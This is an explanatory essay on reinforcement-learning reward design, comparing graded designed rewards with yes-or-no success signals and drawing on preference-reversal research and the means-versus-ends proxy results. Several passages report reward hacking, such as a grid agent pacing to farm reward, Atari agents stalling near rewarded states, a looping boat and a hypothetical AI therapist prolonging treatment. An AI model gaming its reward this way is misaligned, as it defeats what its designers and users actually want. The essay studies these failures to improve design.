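# The difficulty of stating human preferences as reward functions, and whether it favours yes-or-no success signals

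## Rewards, success signals and the question between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number that scores the result, and training changes the program so that it gets higher numbers. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and computer games, controllers for robots, and language models that solve physics problems. In each case, someone first had to decide what should get a high number and what a low one.

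People find it hard to state their preferences as reward functions, and they often get it wrong. One response is to stop trying to express every preference in numbers and reward the program only for success, giving it 1 if it accomplishes the task and 0 if it does not. The question is whether the difficulty justifies this, especially when the environment is complicated.

### Agents, rewards and returns

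The agent is the learning program, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent observes something about its environment, takes an action and receives a single number as a reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. A policy is the agent's way of choosing actions in each situation, and training changes the policy. Many tasks consist of separate episodes, such as one game of chess or one drive across town. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in an episode.

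Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and not at the reward of any single step. Often later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Discounting has a larger effect than it appears to. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture on reward design, Knox calculates this effect for a self-driving car that makes ten decisions a second. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away keeps a tenth of its value and one 46 seconds away keeps a hundredth, so a crash one minute ahead counts for almost nothing. Because most environments involve chance, training maximises the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes.

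A reward function, together with a discount factor, ranks whole courses of events and gambles over them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, illustrate this with a car that can arrive safely (return 10), stay parked (return 0) or crash (return −50). A policy that arrives nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked, though few people would agree with that ranking. Knox uses the same numbers to show how a designer can put the three outcomes in the right order and still get the gambles wrong. With these returns, driving ranks above staying parked whenever fewer than one drive in six ends in a crash.

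Some wishes do not fit this mould at all. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved exactly which ones do. The preferences must satisfy the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out for choice under uncertainty in the 1940s:

- The person can compare any two gambles, if only to be indifferent between them.
- The comparisons do not run in circles.
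- Mixing the same third outcome into both sides of a comparison does not change the answer.
- For any three outcomes in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

A fifth axiom allows rewards to be given step by step. It requires that putting the same step before two futures scales the strength of the preference between them by a fixed discount. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example where step-by-step rewards fail. Two situations each offer two actions, and a person finds every combination equally acceptable except taking the second action in both situations. A reward function that makes the three acceptable combinations equally good must treat both actions as best in each situation, which makes the fourth combination just as good.

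### One grid, three reward functions

For example, an agent is six steps from a goal on a grid of squares. It moves one square at a time, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal. There is no discounting, and the designer wants the agent to get there as fast as possible. Here are three reward functions and the returns they give for three courses of events.

| Course of events | −1 per step until the goal | +1 for each step towards the goal | 1 on arrival, 0 otherwise |
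|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in 6 steps | −6 | 6 | 1 |
| A detour of 10 steps | −10 | 8 | 1 |
| Back and forth for 100 steps, never arriving | −100 | 50 | 0 |

With −1 per step, the return is minus the time taken, and the ranking is the one the designer intended. A reward of +1 for each step towards the goal reverses that ranking. Over an episode, the agent gets the most reward by stepping towards the goal and away again until the episode ends, even though rewarding each good move looks sensible step by step. Knox uses both functions in his lecture and asks whether an agent that maximises the second will ever finish. Without a time limit, it gets more reward by never reaching the goal. This is a small example of reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward through behaviour its designers did not want.

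The last column is a success signal, which is a reward of 1 if the agent accomplished the task and 0 if not. The average of these rewards is the share of attempts that succeeded, so the expected return is the probability of success. Knox makes this point about a board game that gives a reward of 1 for a win, and he recommends reward functions whose return people can interpret this easily.

The success signal, though, gives the straight route and the detour the same return. On a small grid with no time limit, even an agent that moves at random eventually reaches the goal, so its expected return is already 1 and training cannot improve it. A designer who cares about speed has to add a deadline or a discount. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the straight route has a return of about 0.95 and the detour about 0.91, but the expected return is then no longer simply the probability of success.

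A success signal also treats all failures as equal. Abel and colleagues discuss a well-known textbook grid that contains a fire as well as a goal. The task "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still, and a success signal scores both as 0.

### Binary, sparse and learned

People tend to mix up three contrasts when they compare success signals with other rewards. First, a reward can be binary or graded, depending on how many values it can take. Second, it can be sparse, meaning it is zero at almost every step, or dense, meaning it gives the agent feedback at most steps. Third, it can be written or learned. People write a designed reward by choosing features and weights, whereas a reward model learns from human judgements to predict how much people would favour a behaviour.

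These contrasts are independent of each other. The "+1 for each step towards the goal" rule is binary at every step and dense. A reward equal to the winning margin at the end of a game is graded and sparse. A success signal is binary and usually sparse, but the success check, which decides between 1 and 0, can be a program, a trained model or a person.

Current papers use "dense" and "sparse" loosely. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), language models learn to put the parts of a document back in order. There, "dense" means partial credit for a partly correct order and "sparse" means all or nothing, although each answer receives a single number either way. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learns to turn a crystal to a target orientation. Its reward is called "sparse" although it is never zero, since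 the agent receives −1 at every step and 100 on arrival.

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define reward density as the share of possible transitions whose reward exceeds some base level, which need not be zero. Under this definition, a constant reward of −1 with a bonus at the end counts as sparse. They also show that density is a poor measure of difficulty. In a small environment with 101 transitions, three of which led to the goal and were rewarded, they removed up to four of the unrewarded transitions. Density rose, but an agent exploring at random reached the goal less often.

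Having only two values does not by itself make a reward safer, either. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows this by scaling any graded return to lie between 0 and 1 and using it as the probability that the episode is labelled a success. For example, an episode with a return of 0.7 is labelled a success with probability 0.7. The chance of success under any policy then equals its expected scaled return, so maximising one maximises the other. If a designer weighted the graded reward badly, the binary version has the same mistake. Any advantage of success signals must therefore come from what people count as success.

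People design success signals too, because someone has to decide what counts as success. This is true even in Go, where success seems clearest. The program AlphaGo learned from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero at every other step, but Mathewson (2024) points out in *The Reward Problem* that Go's rule sets can, in rare cases, give different results for the same game. The programmers had to adopt one that gives a computable score for any game. For physics problems, the binary reward in *Physics-R1* (2026) is 1 when the model's final answer matches a reference answer, so someone had to write the code that finds the answer and defines a match. Robotics researchers seem to take it for granted that people design success signals. *RDA* (2026), which tests automatic reward writing on simulated robots, puts the benchmarks' success indicators and their hand-crafted dense rewards under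 the same heading, "Human Design".

### The two jobs of reward

A reward function usually both defines the task and guides the agent's learning. Sorg's doctoral dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), separates these roles with the example of a chess program whose designer wants it to win. A reward for winning states that goal exactly, but it comes so rarely that the program may struggle to learn from it. Rewarding the capture of the opponent's queen as well might help. Winning is a terminal goal, wanted for itself, while capturing the queen is an instrumental goal, wanted only because it helps the program win.

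Sorg proposes using two reward functions. The first represents the designer's preferences and is used to evaluate the agent. The agent learns from the second, which the designer chooses so that the agent scores as well as possible on the first. An agent with unlimited ability to plan and learn would gain nothing from this split, but for real agents, which are limited, the best reward to learn from can differ from the one that represents the designer's preferences.

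The true objective is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone has written it down, and the proxy reward is the one used in training. Reward shaping adds reward for intermediate progress to speed up learning, which deliberately moves the proxy away from a bare statement of the task. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but others produce the agent that paces back and forth on the grid. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) therefore advises designers to write down the true reward and the shaping reward separately, and to report the return on each.

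A success signal suits the first job better than the second. When OpenAI trained agents for the team game Dota 2 in 2019, it tried a version that learned only from winning and losing. Mathewson recounts that this version learned about ten times more slowly than the one with shaped rewards. Much newer systems have the same problem. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports on models that learn to solve puzzles by generating video. A success signal alone was enough for mazes, which the starting model already solved fairly often. On two harder puzzles, FlowFree and Sokoban, the starting success rate was close to zero and the model learned little from the signal.

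Training of this kind makes a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and none is reinforced. With a success rate p, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and is zero when p is zero. If a model succeeds once in a thousand tries, less than 1% of its groups of eight attempts will contain a success.

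But denser feedback can do harm. *Physics-R1* recommends a plain correctness reward over a five-part graded one, because some parts rewarded formatting that a model could get right without solving the physics. A reward that guides learning well may define the task badly, and the reverse also happens.

A recent philosophical proposal separates the two roles of reward further. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that in people and animals the reward signal is only evidence about what is valuable, much as light on the retina is evidence about distance. Standard reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses one number both as the signal the agent learns from and as the goal it pursues.

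### The argument for success signals

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. People cannot state their preferences precisely.
2. A designed reward works only if somebody states those preferences precisely.
3. People can state success, or at least recognise it, more easily than they can write graded preferences.
4. Therefore, when the environment is complicated, people should replace designed rewards with success signals.

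Everyday examples make Premise 1 quite plausible. Sorg imagines designing a self-driving car. The designer punishes crashes and rewards arrival, then has to consider speeding, driving on the shoulder and changing lanes too often. Knox and colleagues add fuel, wear, passenger comfort and the interests of pedestrians and cyclists, all of which must be combined into a single number. The first question is why people find this so difficult, and whether the difficulty lies in the preferences themselves or in writing them as a reward function.

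Premise 2 is a stronger claim than it seems. A reward function only has to rank what the agent might do in roughly the right order, without matching the true objective number for number. Designers can test a draft against people's judgements and repair it. How precise a designed reward needs to be depends on how much such careful design can achieve.

Premise 3, that people state goals more accurately than rewards, is an empirical claim. "Reach the goal" is easy to state for a grid. "Drive me home" is harder to specify than it sounds, because somebody has to decide whether a trip counts as a success (a signal of 1) if the car arrives safely after running two red lights.

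Even if all three premises hold, they are about what people can express, so they do not by themselves support a conclusion about how to train an agent. That conclusion also depends on three further questions. Can agents learn complicated tasks from a yes-or-no signal, given that it provides little information when they mostly fail? Are success checks harder to exploit than designed rewards, or can a capable agent exploit both? And what does a success signal leave out, such as damage done while succeeding or the difference between a harmless failure and a disastrous one?

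Someone who accepts premises 1 and 2 could instead conclude that we should stop writing rewards and infer people's preferences from their choices and comparisons. Like a success signal, this approach spares people from putting numbers on what they want, but it can also keep the differences of degree that a yes-or-no signal discards.

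## Why people cannot easily write what they want as numbers

Suppose a commuter helps write the reward function for her self-driving car, and then hates the way it drives. Several things could have gone wrong. She may never have had a settled preference between a fast trip and a smooth one. She may have a preference but not know what it depends on. She may have rewarded something that usually leads to a good trip, such as being on the motorway, instead of the good trip itself. She may want something that no ordinary reward function can represent. Or the car may have met a situation she never thought about.

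It matters which of these happened, because a definition of success avoids some of them and not others.

### Preferences people form while answering

Theories of rational choice assume that what people prefer does not depend on how someone asks them. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic reviewed nearly three decades of experiments in which this assumption failed.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of them on the floor of a Las Vegas casino in the early 1970s. They offered gamblers two bets, paid in chips worth 25 cents:

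- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. Their prices ranked the bets in the opposite order from their choices, and a reward function can match at most one of those rankings.

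The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to address thirteen possible objections to this result, but the reversals persisted. Other economists raised the stakes or laid the money on the desk in front of people, with much the same outcome. The reversals disappeared in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This is mildly good news for reward design, because a designer who trains an agent, watches it and revises the reward also gets repetition and feedback. The casino result therefore probably applies more to the first draft of a reward function than to later ones.

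Asking for a number seems to cause part of the problem. A price is an amount of money, so people who set a price on a bet focus more on the amounts they could win and less on the odds. When Slovic and two colleagues replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as a dinner for two, reversals, in which people choose one bet but set a higher price on the other, fell from 41% to 24%.

Another experiment in the review is closer to what reward designers do. People compared two highway safety programmes. Programme X saved more lives than programme Y but cost more for each life saved, and 67% of people chose it. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing, and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers imply which programme they would have chosen given the original figures. For instance, someone who wrote that X would match Y at $40 million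 should reject X at its actual cost of $55 million. Only 4% of these inferred choices favoured X.

Writing reward weights is like filling in the missing figure. The designer has to say how many minutes of delay are as bad as one hard stop, or how many dollars a scuffed wall is worth. If the highway result carries over, people could write weights carefully and still reject the behaviour those weights favour. The experiment shows that people's numbers and choices disagree, but not which are right.

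Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) argue more generally that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to work out specific preferences from more basic values. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, found that people reversed their risk preferences when the method of asking changed. This complicates reward design, because the returns for arriving, staying parked and crashing commit the designer to a precise attitude to risk.

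People hold some preferences firmly without having to construct them, such as not wanting to be in a crash. But more complicated environments produce more trade-offs that people have never considered, which strengthens the premise that people cannot state their preferences precisely.

This also gives designed rewards a defence, because a reward function cannot misrepresent a preference that does not exist yet. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic advised people who survey the public about environmental policy to work like architects, building something defensible, rather than like archaeologists, uncovering what is already there. On that view, arguing over the weights in a reward function is a reasonable way to settle what one wants.

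### Preferences whose reasons people do not know

A person can have a firm preference and still be wrong about what it depends on. This mistake can end up in a designed reward, because the designer has to specify which features matter and how much each one counts.

The most famous evidence comes from a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson, in which passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings.

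Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found that people sometimes gave reasons for choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Even after counting what participants revealed in later interviews, the researchers put detection at no more than 26%.

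Most participants gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some praised features that only the swapped face had. Independent raters found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices.

How widely these findings apply is disputed. Little depends on a choice between strangers' faces, and Johansson and colleagues accept that people can form very specific intentions. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about. But even if people know which option they prefer, they may not know what caused the preference, and that is a problem for reward design. They can answer "Which of these two trips was better?" from the preference alone, but to answer "How much does smoothness matter to you?" they need to know what lies behind it.

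Decision analysts have tested answers to the second kind of question directly. Their standard method scores each feature from 0 for the worst available option to 1 for the best, then multiplies each score by a weight. The right weight for a feature therefore depends on how far apart the best and worst options are on that feature.

Suppose our commuter gives travel time a weight of 0.6 and smoothness a weight of 0.4. In a large city, her possible routes take between 10 and 60 minutes. The weight of 0.6 is spread over 50 minutes, so each minute is worth 0.012, and she would accept 33 extra minutes of travel to get the smoothest ride instead of the roughest. In a small town, her routes take between 10 and 12 minutes. Each minute is now worth 0.3, and she would accept only 80 extra seconds for the same gain in smoothness. To keep the original trade-off, with weights that still sum to 1, she would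 have to cut the weight on time from 0.6 to about 0.06.

People do not fully adjust the weight they give a feature when its range changes. In the two experiments of *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, people who stated the importance of each feature directly gave weights that did not respond to the range at all. Weights did respond when the question made people consider trade-offs or the whole step from worst to best, but not enough. *Benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* reviews the literature using an index on which 1 means full adjustment. Every study scored below 1, often well below 0.3.

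*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* tested whether people reasonably stick to some natural range they have in mind when they say how important a thing is, and found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than the others.

Designers can avoid the rescaling by writing rewards in natural units, such as −0.012 per minute. But "time matters more to me than comfort" doesn't imply that number or any other, because it leaves out how much comfort the person would give up to save a minute. Someone has to ask about particular amounts, which raises the same difficulties as the highway experiment.

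### Rewarding means as if they were ends

Even people who know what they want may reward the wrong things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) opens with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them to be healthy. An assistant that wrongly assumes she enjoys them will cook her more vegetables, when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

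This looks like a mild error, since vegetables do make Alice healthier. Marklund and colleagues show that it can be as bad as an error can get. Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

- **The common state** has a reward of 0. If the agent moves, it has a small chance of reaching the halfway state, and otherwise it remains where it is.
- **The halfway state** has a reward of −1. If the agent moves, it reaches the goal. If it stays, it remains halfway.
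- **The goal** has a large reward, and the agent then returns to the common state.

The process never ends, so a policy's score is its average reward per step. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 20 and an agent that tries to leave the common state has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding at each step. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one step halfway and one at the goal. It collects a total reward of 19 every 102 steps on average, or about 0.19 per step, and no policy does better.

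Suppose the designer gets everything right except the proxy reward in the halfway state, which is set to 1 instead of −1 because the agent has to pass through that state to reach the goal. Under this proxy, always moving earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, but staying halfway earns 1 a step. The trained agent therefore goes to the halfway state and never leaves. Its true reward is −1 a step, the worst any policy can do. A condition that Marklund and colleagues derive in the extended version of the paper implies that any proxy reward above about 0.2 in the halfway state is enough to cause this.

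Their general result uses the idea of a state's value, which is the reward an agent can expect from that state onwards if it acts as well as possible, measured relative to the long-run average. The halfway state has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away. A proxy reward conflates the two if it is a blend of them:

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V

Here r̂ is the proxy reward, r is the true reward and V is the value. The formula includes the constants c (positive) and k because scaling or shifting all the rewards doesn't change which policy is best. The number β, above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. The numbers for the example are as follows, with the value of the common state set to zero.

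| | Common state | Halfway state | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| Proxy: 90% reward, 10% value | 0 | 0.96 | 19.98 |

The proxy in the last row is nearly perfect at the goal and ranks the goal far above everything else. Yet an agent trained on it will stay halfway, because it collects 0.96 a step there, compared with 0.21 if it always moved. A blend with only about 6% value is enough to cause this.

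Theorem 1 extends this to any degree of conflation, however slight. If the degree of conflation is at least β, the goal's reward is above 9/β², and the chance of leaving the common state is below β/3, then every policy that maximises the proxy earns −1 a step. With 10% conflation, this means a reward above 900 and a chance below 1 in 30. These bounds are far from tight, since the example already goes wrong with a reward of 20.

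The theorem covers only this three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the agent cannot often visit the highly rewarded states but can often visit states that have a high value and a reward well below average. Many real tasks are like this, because finishing a task usually ends the opportunity to earn reward from it, whereas an agent can stay close to finishing for a long time. The researchers also acknowledge that real reward functions are unlikely to be exact blends of reward and value, and they leave a looser definition to future work.

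They also point to real agents that got stuck in this way. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games using rewards learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the agent kept moving left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him. Hand-written rewards have had similar results. In a boat-race game, an agent that was rewarded for hitting targets along the course drove in circles and hit the same ones repeatedly, without completing the lap. Another agent, which was rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, circled the goal without finishing.

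In one hypothetical case, an AI therapist treats a patient who washes his hands compulsively. Human therapists ask such patients to hold back for a minute, then for longer and longer, until they recover. If the reward function gives credit for each short abstention, the AI therapist gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise for ever, because a cured patient stops coming. A sensible company would notice and fix this, but the next version of the system might settle on a different intermediate step.

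This mistake can also arise when rewards are learned from people's choices between two courses of events, because people naturally consider what will happen next. Theorem 2 concerns a standard learning method that assumes people judge only what they have seen. If people compare single steps from the same starting point and take the future into account, the method learns the value function, up to a constant, which completely conflates reward with value. Theorem 3 implies that the agent in the three-state example then stays halfway even if the goal is worth barely more than 1. If people compare longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

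### Preferences that no step-by-step reward can represent

So far the trouble has been with people. Reward functions have limits of their own. In the usual kind, each reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the state that follows. Abel and colleagues asked which tasks such functions can express, and considered three ways of stating a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable
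- a ranking of policies, which may leave some of them uncompared
- a ranking of trajectories, such as preferring to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, but also accepting a subgoal within twenty

For each of these, they proved that some tasks have no reward function that fits.

Consider a household robot that puts away plates and glasses in two cupboards. Its owner wants all the plates in one cupboard and all the glasses in the other, but doesn't care which is which. Suppose the reward depends only on what the robot is holding and where it puts it. As in the earlier example with two situations and two actions, both acceptable arrangements can earn the highest reward only if each item earns the same reward in either cupboard. But then putting everything in the left cupboard earns just as much. The owner can state her wish clearly in one sentence, but no reward function of this form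 can express it.

Abel and colleagues also checked whether such cases are rare. They generated small random environments, most with four states and three actions, and picked sets of acceptable policies at random. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

This is probably the easiest of the difficulties to fix. If the robot's state includes what each cupboard already contains, the owner's wish is simple to reward. Designers can also let rewards depend on the whole history, although the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. When a suitable reward function exists, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding it, given the task and a full description of the environment. The algorithm works only if any number can be used as a reward. Restricting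 rewards to finitely many values can make a reward function harder to find, because a version of the problem then becomes NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

### Situations nobody listed

Designers usually lack that full description of the environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. A designer who is unsure which environment the agent will be in may therefore be unable to write a correct reward function, even if they understand the task perfectly.

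Designers cannot list every situation in advance, because even twenty yes-or-no facts about a street (is it raining, is there a cyclist, is the traffic light broken) combine into more than a million situations. They instead use a formula that adds up a few weighted features. The formula gives a number for every situation, including those the designer never imagined, and gives zero weight to anything it leaves out.

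Lawyers and economists have long dealt with a similar problem. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every circumstance, and practically all are. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield have compared reward functions to such contracts. They stress that contracts between people work anyway because law and custom fill the gaps. A courier who has promised to deliver a parcel by noon knows he may not drive through a playground to do it, although the contract doesn't mention playgrounds. An agent trained only on a reward for delivery by noon has no law or custom to fill that gap.

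A longer list of penalties helps only in the situations it covers. As Fischhoff and colleagues would add, people may not know what they want in other situations until they face them.

### How much of this a definition of success avoids

Success signals help most when people confuse means with ends. In the three-state example, if the agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, always moving earns 1 every 102 steps and staying halfway earns nothing. The agent therefore does what the designer intended, even though the signal leaves out the drawback of passing through the halfway state.

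That omission is harmless only because the goal is worth much more than the agent loses on the way to it. If the goal were worth 0.5, each trip would lose 0.5 overall and the agent should stay in the common state, but the success signal would still make it keep repeating the trip. The designer also has to pick the right goal. People can mistake a milestone for success, just as they can assign it too much reward. If the therapy company counts a session as successful whenever the patient holds back for a minute, it repeats the original mistake in its definition of success.

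Step-by-step rewards could not express the wish about the cupboards, but a success check can, by testing at the end whether the plates and glasses are in separate cupboards. More generally, a check of the whole episode can separate any set of acceptable trajectories from the rest, but it can't rank the acceptable ones. A designer who prefers the goal but would settle for the subgoal therefore has to give up that preference or go back to graded rewards.

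Whether a yes-or-no signal avoids the problem of choosing weights depends on who does the checking. If a person judges each finished trip, she never has to explain her reasons, and it matters less that she might get them wrong. If a program does it, someone has to write down criteria, such as arriving within 30 minutes with at most two hard stops. A trip of 29 minutes with two hard stops then succeeds, and a smooth trip of 31 minutes fails. The designer has still traded time against comfort by choosing these thresholds. How much time matters also still depends on the range of trip times. In the small town, where every route takes 10 to 12 minutes, the 30-minute limit has no effect.

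Asking a yes-or-no question does not settle an unsettled preference. A commuter with no fixed view on whether a slow, smooth trip is acceptable still has none when she must answer yes or no. The format may even influence her answer. In the highway experiment, people who simply chose gave more weight to the most important feature, lives saved, than people who had to supply a figure. These experiments did not test judgements of success, but if those work in a similar way, people will tend to approve trips that got them to their destination and overlook the drawbacks.

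Unforeseen situations affect a programmed success check as much as a designed reward. Damage that the definition of success omits leaves the signal at 1. A person who inspects the result, however, can object to a broken vase without having listed vases in advance, as long as she sees the pieces.

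## The case for rewarding only success

The case for success signals begins with advice that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook. They tell designers to measure what they want to happen in the environment, rather than how they think the agent should behave. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. If it is scored on how much dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift, it does best by cleaning the floor, tipping the dirt back out and cleaning it up again. If it gets a point for each clean square at each moment, it has to keep the floor clean to score well.

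Knox advises designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them," and points out that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give almost the same advice in their textbook on reinforcement learning. They say a designer who knows something useful about how to do the task should build it into the agent's starting policy, or into its first estimates of how good each situation is, and leave the reward alone. They would not reward a chess program for taking pieces, because it might learn to do that and lose the game.

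This is good advice against rewarding means, but a designer can follow it without using a success signal. A point per clean square is a graded, dense reward, and Russell and Norvig suggest that the designer might also subtract something for electricity and noise. Their automated taxi should be safe, fast, legal, comfortable and profitable, and they accept that these goals conflict and the designer will have to trade them off. The reward of −1 per step on the grid also measures an outcome, the time taken. The case for scoring outcomes as a plain yes or no therefore needs a further argument.

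### A return people can read, with no weights to choose

One reason is that people can tell what the expected return means, because it is simply the probability of success.

By contrast, the reward function for crossing road junctions that Isele and colleagues published in 2018, and that Knox quotes, gives the car −0.01 for every step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. An average return of −0.5 could come from an overcautious car that always takes 150 steps and never crashes, or from one that takes 50 steps and crashes once in every eleven attempts. Few people would call these cars equally good, but the designer can't tell from the average return alone which one she has. A success rate also leaves out information, since it counts a crash and a missed deadline alike, but at least people know what it measures.

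A success signal also leaves no weights to choose. Suppose the agent gets a reward of a for success or b for failure, once, at the end of the episode, and succeeds with probability p. Without discounting, its expected return is

b + (a − b)·p

When a task can only succeed or fail, a policy's expected reward rises with its probability of success, as long as success earns more than failure. Rewards of 1 and 0 therefore rank policies in the same order as rewards of 1,000 and −7, so the designer can't get the sizes wrong.

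With three outcomes, she can, as in the example of the car, which could arrive, stay parked or crash. Chess has the same problem because games can end in a draw. Tournaments count a draw as half a win, and a program trained on that scale would be indifferent between a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing. Football leagues used to give two points for a win and one for a draw, but later raised a win to three to encourage attacking play. Each further outcome adds another number to choose.

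To make chess a yes-or-no task, the designer has to decide whether a draw counts as success. This is still a choice about what a draw is worth, but the only options are 0 and 1. Setting a threshold in a programmed success check, such as a limit on journey time, involves the same kind of choice. People who find weights hard to judge may well find this simpler, although the value they want may lie between 0 and 1.

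### Methods the designers did not think of

A success signal also leaves the agent free to find its own way to succeed. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and its only reward was the result of each game. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, credit it with fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play both games. Rewarding the program for playing like good human players would have discouraged it from finding those strategies.

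Silver and Sutton give a more recent example from mathematics. AlphaProof, another DeepMind program, started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs. It then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs, and it learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

They argue that human judges limit what an agent can learn. An expert who scores each proposed action by how sensible it looks will mark down a good strategy that she doesn't recognise, and the agent will learn to avoid it. Knox makes a similar claim about reinforcement learning in general. He thinks that if the designer specifies the problem well, an agent could perform far better than anything people can demonstrate or pick out by comparing examples.

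The evidence for rewarding only success is strong, but it comes from settings where the agent can do little harm on the way to success. Every legal move in chess is acceptable, as is every valid step in a proof, so the designer loses nothing by leaving the method open. In a house or on a road, the agent could find a method that the designer didn't foresee and would have forbidden.

### Conditions on the whole episode

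A judge who waits until the end of an episode can consider its whole history, which the step-by-step rewards that Abel and colleagues studied cannot take into account. She can require a courier robot to collect the parcel before going to the office, or to recharge no more than once. A programmer who wants a bug fixed can require that the new test passes and that all the old ones still pass.

For this to work, the agent has to remember enough to meet the condition. At a junction, the courier robot needs to know whether it already has the parcel. This is easy for a language model whose input includes a transcript of its earlier steps, but harder for a controller that acts only on its latest camera image.

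The advantage also comes from judging the whole episode rather than from using only two values. A judge who scored each finished episode out of ten could apply the same conditions and rank the episodes that met them. This is therefore a good argument against step-by-step rewards but a weak one against graded scores.

### Where the yes or no comes from

The rules of a game supply the success signal. A program can play millions of games, and scoring each one takes almost no computation, which helps explain why so many early successes of reinforcement learning were in games such as backgammon, chess, Go and poker. Silver and Sutton describe these as closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward. They concede that the agents of that era did not progress to open-ended problems, which have many possible rewards that seem ill-defined.

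Outside games, the designer can show the agent the result she wants, as a target state or a photograph. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward at each step as

r = (1 − γ) × the probability that the next state is the goal

The return is then a probability too (or a probability density, if the states are continuous). It is the chance that the agent will be at the goal at a random future moment, with nearer moments more likely to be picked. With γ = 0.99, that moment is on average 100 steps away. On the grid described earlier, an agent that walks straight to the goal in six steps and stays there has a return of 0.95. If it spends one step at the goal and then leaves for good, its return is less than 0.01.

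Eysenbach and colleagues like this reward because nobody has to specify how to measure the distance to the goal. Their algorithm trains a neural network to distinguish states that followed a given action from states picked at random, without ever calculating the reward. The agent then chooses the action that, according to the network, is most likely to lead to the goal. The method also works when the agent sees only images.

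A single picture usually asks for too much, though. A photograph of a tidy desk fixes the position of every pen and the light from the window, and the owner probably cares about neither. Several examples of success can solve this, because a classifier can learn what they have in common. Stanford CS 224R's *Learning Rewards*, a lecture from a course on deep reinforcement learning, explains the method with a robot that has to put a pencil case behind a notebook:

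1. The designer collects images in which the pencil case is behind the notebook and images in which it is not.
2. She trains a classifier to tell them apart.
3. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's output as its reward.

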